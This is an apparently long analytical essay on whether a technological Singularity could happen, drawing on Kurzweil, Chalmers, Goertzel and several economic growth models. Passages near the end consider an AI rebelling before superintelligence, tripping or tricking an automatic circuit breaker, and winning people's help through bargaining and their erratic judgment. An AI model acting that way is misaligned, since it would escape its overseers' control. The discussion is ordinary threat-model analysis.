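| Accelerating returns | A new technology takes over whenever an old one stops improving, and cheaper computing speeds up most other fields |
| Copied or enhanced minds | Engineers can emulate brains or greatly improve them, cheaply and in large numbers |
| Automation across the economy | Machines take over nearly every task that production depends on, including physical ones |

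### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his argument from exponential trends the law of accelerating returns. He expects faster than exponential growth in some industries, because success attracts resources. Computer chips, for example, get better every year while the industry's budget grows too.

Ray Kurzweil doesn't expect any single technology to improve forever. Each one improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off, which builds pressure to find a replacement. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He therefore sees the long exponential growth in computing power as a series of shorter S-shaped curves.

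The forecaster Theodore Modis objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for good, and that a logistic curve fits real growth better. On such a curve,

growth rate = r × (1 − x/M),

where x is the current level, M is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. When x has reached 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of r, so the curve looks exponential although only a hundredfold increase remains. Modis thought that this was about all we could expect after the "knee" of the curve, where Kurzweil expects the explosion.

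Kurzweil can accept this for each technology. Four successive S-curves, each bringing a hundredfold gain, produce a 100-million-fold gain overall. So the dispute is about whether another technology will always be ready to take over, and past successes can't guarantee that. Crewed spaceflight had no such successor, and anyone who extrapolated from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long ago. McDermott criticized Kurzweil's book as well, and Goertzel responded to both in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007).

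The other premise, that cheaper computing speeds up most other fields, has less support. The neuroscientist David Linden pointed out that sequencing genomes has become exponentially cheaper while our understanding of genetics has grown slowly. The economist William Nordhaus calculated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet productivity growth in the United States peaked in the 1950s. Even Kurzweil, in a passage from his 2024 book quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, calls the slowdown in measured productivity growth since the 1990s a great economic mystery.

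Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, as neural implants gradually take over more of their thinking. Hutter doubts that the merger would last. A biological brain has limited capacity, so only the artificial part of an augmented brain could keep growing, and it would eventually make the biological part superfluous. If he is right, merging delays the point at which people fall behind, but machine intelligence still does most of the thinking.

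### Copied and enhanced minds

One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was improving human brains. Hutter thinks that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. He uses "singularity" to mean infinite change in a finite time, so his objection might not apply to a less extreme version. Genetic enhancement would still be slow, because each improved generation has to grow up before it can design the next.

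Brain emulation avoids this delay, since an emulated engineer can be copied in working order and run on faster hardware. A million emulated engineers thinking 100 times as fast as people would do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year, even if none were more intelligent than the person they came from. If everything in their virtual world sped up equally, they would not notice the change, but their inventions could still cause a Singularity in the outside world.

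Hanson has studied what an economy of such emulations might look like. His estimate of its speed comes partly from the history of growth. By the figures that Hutter quotes, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore became about 278 times faster and then 60 times faster. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to

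15 years / 60 = 3 months, or 15 years / 278 ≈ 20 days.

Hanson suggested that an economy of brain emulations could double every month, or possibly every week. If it doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, without any one emulation or company pulling ahead of the others.

Hanson's own formal model predicts much slower growth than monthly doubling. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth in the model starts at 4.3% a year and rises to about 40% once machine intelligence is widespread, a rate at which the economy doubles every two years. Monthly doubling would also require mines, factories and power stations to double every month, which fast thinking alone can't achieve.

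### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano's "slow" takeoff ends in growth as fast as a "fast" one. He expects that before anyone builds very powerful AI, slightly weaker systems will already have changed the economy. He therefore expects economic output to double over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in one year (100% growth).

Suppose successive doublings of output take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, yet the last three doublings multiply output by eight in seven years. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite one year later.

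*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a large population of AI researchers might produce such an acceleration. The cost of running an AI of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would increase AI's total research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If the two were equal at the start of a year, their combined total would grow about 13-fold by the end of it. The paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

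The paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug development, where some experiments are slow. The forecast could come true without one system doing all the research or a takeoff within days.

The paper illustrates a tenfold acceleration by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into a decade, so that people walk on the Moon in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Because people wouldn't think any faster, it would be like living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Whether this meets Goertzel's definition is debatable. A well-informed person might still follow the main developments at ten times the usual pace, though hardly at a hundred times.

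### How automation could make growth explode

The economist William Nordhaus concluded that the effect on growth of machines replacing workers depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. Firms can keep replacing scarce inputs with cheap computing only if this elasticity is above 1. The same threshold applies to substitution between computing power and research labour.

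In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and the technology in capital improves by 10% a year. Capital gradually replaces labour until the economy consists almost entirely of machines that produce more machines. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though the workers' share of income is shrinking towards zero. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. An economic Singularity therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

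Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date.

Automating all production of goods is enough for Type I. Output then grows at the rate

g + sA − δ,

where A is the output per unit of capital, g is the rate at which A improves, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With A = 0.4, g = 2%, s = 20% and δ = 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year. A doubles after 35 years, which raises growth to 13%, and after another 35 years growth reaches 29%. So even a fully automated economy could take a lifetime to reach explosive growth if research continued at its usual pace.

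Automating research as well as production can produce a Type II explosion. More capital then yields more ideas, which raise output across the economy, and the extra output pays for more capital. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, automating half of the tasks in production and half of those in research can be enough, provided that ideas raise output strongly.

### Weak links

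Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 more natural, because most products need many different steps. The essential tasks that improve most slowly then limit total output. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy gets closer and closer to full automation, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because machine output becomes so cheap that most spending goes to the few things people still do.

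Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much weak links matter. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work that a person could do remotely, which they estimate at about a third.

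| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinite software productivity | Gain from infinite productivity in cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten or rewiring an old building.

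In one simulation of future growth that includes research, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks. The second simulation is an example of a Singularity without a hard takeoff, since growth accelerates for over thirty years before it explodes.

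The forecasts depend on an uncertain estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

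Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after the blogger heard Jones speak, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Breaking one link can break the chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could still help someone cripple the financial system.

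### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. They argue that AI able to do human work would remove an old limit on growth, which is that people can invest in more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. With such AI, investment would increase the supply of workers as well as machines.

Research makes this effect stronger. Let r be the returns to research effort, as in the debate over AI software, and let b measure how output responds to more capital, including AI workers. If b = 1, doubling the capital doubles output. Growth accelerates if

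r + b > 1.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, far below the estimates for AI software. Research alone would therefore not sustain an acceleration, but b only has to be slightly above 0.68 for the two together to do so.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth could exceed 30% without any technological progress. They estimate that the hardware for an AI as capable as an average worker might cost about $15,000, if its software were as efficient as the human brain. Saving 20% of output would then be enough to build AI workers at an explosive rate. In their model, delays in investment reduce the growth rate only slightly. They add that rapid automation could cause a large but temporary surge in output.

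They complain that many sceptics mention bottlenecks without calculating how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. Jones and Tonetti have since done this calculation and found that a few hard-to-automate tasks could prevent an explosion. But both sides agree that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find the same across a wide range of models. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines can do the last essential tasks, if they ever can. The third route therefore depends as much on robotics and care work as on progress in AI research.

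*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) argues that a Singularity doesn't require machines to be easy to substitute for workers from the start. In its model, machines and data increase together. Either one alone produces only limited growth, even though data never wears out, but together they make output infinite in finite time. An elasticity of substitution below 1 today therefore doesn't rule out a Singularity if automation keeps changing which tasks need people.

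Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against being confident in this estimate because it relies on using models to predict growth far outside the range of the data economists tested them on.

### Is there any sign of it in the economy?

Nordhaus defined the Singularity as growth above 20% a year and proposed six tests for whether it is approaching. His threshold is close to the 19% annual growth implied by Christiano's four-year doubling. In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of the tests and dropped the other three, mostly because the data were too hard to obtain or interpret.

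| Sign of a Singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | No | Dropped |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped |

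Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that a Singularity was about a hundred years away or more. One was capital's share of income, which was rising by just under half a percentage point a year and at that rate would reach 80% around 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20% at roughly that point. But in his model growth accelerates into a Singularity, so a linear extrapolation is a poor way to date it. His tests were better evidence that no Singularity had begun than that none would come this century.

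The Stanford lab tracks twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive sign of a transformation. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. They are weaker evidence than their rating suggests, because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Growth in output and productivity, which a Singularity would have to change most, showed no break from trend. Philip Trammell, a researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, saw little evidence of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

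One recent figure looks more promising. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an earlier average of 1.4% (Fortune, 2026). One good year could have many causes, and 2.7% is far below 20%. Brynjolfsson also found a small group of companies whose AI agents do weeks of work in hours, while many other companies still use AI very little.

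Evidence from inside the AI industry is also mixed. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tentatively estimated that AI progress was still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though both the data and the model were highly uncertain. Investors are betting on much faster progress. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense if the companies expect a boom that multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. The companies may be wrong, and a gain of that size in one sector would still fall far short of explosive growth across the economy.

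## Which step does human inertia block?

Human inertia is the slowness or unwillingness of people and institutions to build, adopt or support a new technology. Its three forms threaten different premises. If people refuse to build advanced AI, or forbid others to, the capability premise or the loop premise fails. If they build it but are slow to use what it offers, the impact premise is in doubt. If institutions are slow to provide chips, electricity, laboratories and permits, that mainly weakens the speed premise.

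In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, Goertzel dated the Singularity by extending curves of technological progress in various areas. Such a forecast already allows for some inertia, because people quarrelled over budgets, waited for permits and ignored good inventions while those curves were rising. Only an increase in inertia would then be a reason to move the date back. But a curve of computing power per dollar includes the delays of chip makers and leaves out those of hospitals that are slow to buy computers. Since Goertzel's Singularity requires changes of practical importance, slow adoption could still delay it. His *Semihard Takeoff* deals more directly with how institutions would react.

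### Refusing to build it

Chalmers divides the motivational defeaters into disinclination, where most people don't want to create advanced AI, and active prevention, where somebody stops those who do, perhaps by legal, financial or military means.

Which premise fails depends on when people stop developing AI. If they stop before AI can do the work of AI designers, the capability premise is false. If they stop afterwards, AI could improve itself but nobody lets it, so the loop premise is false. Chalmers's argument holds in both cases, because its conclusion that there will be superintelligence applies only "absent defeaters". The argument alone can't support a forecast, because the forecaster also has to say how likely the defeaters are.

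People have refused technologies before. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and many countries forbid it. Frontier AI might be easier to police than cloning, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of chips from a few suppliers. Some developers are cautious too, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Claims Journal reported that nonprofits went to court in November 2026 to seek a halt to frontier AI development.

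But unlike cloning people, AI offers great profit and military advantage. Vinge asked in 1993 whether progress towards superhuman intelligence could be avoided. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued that people had so much to gain that they would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and would add it as a third mechanism alongside the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion. Chalmers heard a military version of the argument from cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

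So far the evidence favours Vinge. The lawsuit is only a request, and an American court order would not bind developers in other countries. Meanwhile, forecasters expected the largest American technology companies to roughly double their capital investment in 2026.

Disinclination is a weak obstacle under competition, because nearly every capable developer has to share it. Suppose that each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is then

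- 0.9³ ≈ 73% with three developers;
- 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with ten;
- 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% with thirty.

In practice, developers' decisions depend on one another, since a developer whose rivals stop has less reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in transformative AI creates some of the pressure to build it first. If they are right, the race depends partly on what its participants expect, and it could slow down if they expected a smaller prize or trusted one another to stop. The West Point argument, for instance, applies to a ban by one country but not to a ban that its rivals have joined and can verify.

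Active prevention does not need everyone's consent, but it has to last, and Chalmers thinks it might not succeed indefinitely. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 34 years would be even, and its chance of lasting a century would be about 13%. Because Chalmers's timescale runs to centuries, such a ban would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Enforcement would also become harder if better software let developers do the same work with fewer chips, although a ban on research should slow that trend.

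In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel claims that only a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship, or a war that destroyed modern society, could stop a takeoff lasting a few years. The claim seems too strong while the leading models need so much specialized hardware. A treaty between the countries that make the chips and those that host the data centres would be hard to negotiate, but it would not require a dictatorship.

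A partial ban could hold back most developers and still make the single-system premise more plausible. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book of the same name, reports Bostrom's view that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. If the approved group kept working under such a rule, it would have few rivals or none.

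Chalmers adds that the machines themselves might be unwilling to create successors. Their designers might make them so, or an AI might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. It might also be able to stop others from creating one. This obstacle does not depend on people reacting in time, so it could end a takeoff too fast for anyone to interrupt.

### Slow adoption

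The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that depends on people and institutions. They count those as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, explains the three stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider most recent progress in generative AI to be invention. More chips may speed up invention but do little to speed up a law firm's decision to change how it works.

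In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came around the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work.

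The slides also include early figures on AI, from about 2024. Some 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The productivity figures are a quarter of the figures for hours, so the estimate implies that people are 25% more productive while they use AI. At that rate, even using AI in every working hour would raise productivity by 25% once. Spread over ten years, this is about 2.3% a year, far short of a Singularity.

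These figures are a poor guide to late 2026, partly because more people now use AI. Surveying the hours in which people use AI also makes sense only for a tool that somebody operates, because it misses the hours that agents work alone. OpenAI's agents already work far more hours than its researchers do. If agents take over whole tasks, people could spend less time using AI while AI does more of the work.

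Economic statistics don't settle the matter either. Slow adoption would explain why output and productivity have stayed on trend, but so would AI that is not yet good enough to replace most work. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often organizations fail to use AI for tasks it can already do reliably.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants Narayanan and Kapoor that benchmarks don't always measure real-world usefulness, that a capable system may still be unreliable, and that diffusion is slow where mistakes are dangerous. But it argues that they understate AI's impact, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This objection is mainly about how large the change will be, so someone could accept it and still expect the change to take forty years.

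A better objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI can help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a company's procedures, connect its old software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. New companies also don't have to wait for old ones to adapt. If law firms are slow to buy an AI research tool, its makers could open their own law firm. They would still need licences, clients and courts willing to hear their cases, so starting a competitor works better in lightly regulated industries such as software than in law or medicine.

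Some predictions about adoption have also been too cautious. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had admitted that his figure was only notional, and he underestimated how far the internet would spread rather than how quickly. It still took decades to reach that level.

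Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Their criticism identifies a gap in many arguments for the impact premise, though it doesn't show that institutions will hold AI back. Anyone who expects rapid change in medicine, for example, should explain how AI will get through or around clinical trials and hospital purchasing.

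Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a summary of their reply, they stressed that meaningful integration takes time even when everybody has instant access to AI tools. They also found it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, because the two sides make different assumptions about how technology changes society.

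The "normal technology" view is also hard to refute, because it allows AI to be as transformative as electricity. One useful test would be how long most organizations take to let AI do a task once it can do that task reliably. If that delay shrank from decades to months in ordinary industries, the comparison with electricity would fail, regardless of how fast AI itself was improving.

Slow adoption makes a Singularity in the broad sense less likely, and would delay it, but doesn't make it impossible. One of Narayanan's slides has the heading "Adoption happens at human speed", and change that depends on people is limited by how fast they adopt it. But Goertzel's definition concerns what an individual mind can follow. If a million organizations each adopted new technology at a comfortable pace, the total might still be too much for any one person to follow, even in outline.

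### Slow supply

Even people who are eager to build and use AI have to wait for chips, power stations, laboratories and permits. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature end because a resource such as energy runs out. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could then find new ways to exploit energy. He says much the same about money and other social resources.

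His answer concerns whether there will be enough resources, but the speed premise depends more on how soon they arrive. A country might have plenty of energy and still take years to approve a power line.

Chalmers admits that the line between a shortage and a lack of ability is blurry. Suppose an AI designs a much better chip but has to wait five years for a factory to make it. We could call the AI a capable designer with a slow supplier, or say that it can't yet create a successor. Either way, the five years count against the speed premise.

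The Covid-19 vaccines show how large such delays can be, and how far people can reduce them. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, eleven months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Yet eleven months was far faster than the previous record of about four years, for the mumps vaccine.

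Some of those eleven months were unavoidable, because researchers had to wait for volunteers to develop immunity and for enough people to catch the disease. But the comparison with mumps suggests that institutions can work several times faster when governments want something badly enough. This supports Loosemore and Goertzel's prediction that whole economies would turn to the task once somebody had a working AGI. If the same effort cut the time for a new chip factory from four years to one, an intelligence explosion that depended on new factories could still happen within a decade or two, but not within days.

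Slow institutions seriously hinder the chip technology and chip production loops, but they hardly affect the software loop until it needs more hardware.

### Does a hard takeoff escape inertia?

Human inertia could still block a takeoff that lasts only an afternoon if the AI needs something from people, even though committees would have no time to meet and customers no time to hesitate. The table compares what an AI would need from people in a hard takeoff and in a rise lasting decades.

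| | Hard takeoff | Rise over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | People build the first system and let it run | The same |
| During the rise | Little or nothing, if it already has enough chips and data | Money, chips, power and permission, again and again |
| Before the world changes | Adopters, or a way to act without them | Adopters at each stage |

Human inertia therefore hinders the gradual routes most, because they depend on people's cooperation throughout. It has less effect on a loop inside one machine, but it matters again once the machine has to affect the world.

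Refusing to build the first system works equally well against both kinds of rise. For a hard takeoff, it may also be the last chance to refuse, unless people have prepared a safeguard that works without them. A commenter on *Semihard Takeoff* argues that an AI that rebelled before it was superintelligent would still need many rounds of self-improvement, and that these would be visible from outside and could trip an automatic circuit breaker, which would not depend on slow human reactions. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could trick any such device, so the breaker would have to trip before the AI became superintelligent.

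While AI capability is rising, a hard takeoff can avoid being slowed by human inertia only if the self-improvement loop runs without people. At today's companies, people are still part of that loop, and each decision they make could take longer than an entire hard takeoff.

Narayanan gives another reason why human inertia might slow the self-improvement loop itself. He argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, developers need people to use their systems before they can improve them, so slow adoption also slows innovation. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop.

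This argument is weaker for AI research than for most other work, because AI companies are their own customers. Their models can practise programming and run experiments on the company's computers without waiting for a hospital or a law firm to sign a contract. But a system can't learn how patients respond to a treatment, or how ministers respond to a proposal, without access to those people or very good records of their responses. A system might therefore become far better than people at AI research in a day and still lack the experience to surpass them in nearly all fields, and so not yet be a superintelligence.

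When the rise is over, the system needs people again, or some way to do without them. In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel expects an AGI near human level to get certain people's help by doing some of what they want in return. He thinks society's disorganization and people's erratic judgment would give it plenty of opportunities. A superintelligence would presumably bargain better. It also wouldn't have to win over the average hospital or ministry, because one eager company or government might be enough to get it started. Averages such as the share of work hours in which people use AI are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the keenest adopter would act.

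The system could also try to act through machines alone, but physical processes would still take time. Another commenter on Goertzel's post cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that energy requirements would limit self-replicating nanomachines to roughly the speed of biology. At that speed, nanomachines that got out of control would take about as long to spread as a pandemic.

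The earlier invented example therefore fits only part of the inertia objection. In that example, an objection to gradual change left the 10% probability of a hard takeoff with an impact unchanged. Slow suppliers may also leave it unchanged, but slow adopters reduce it unless the system can do without them.
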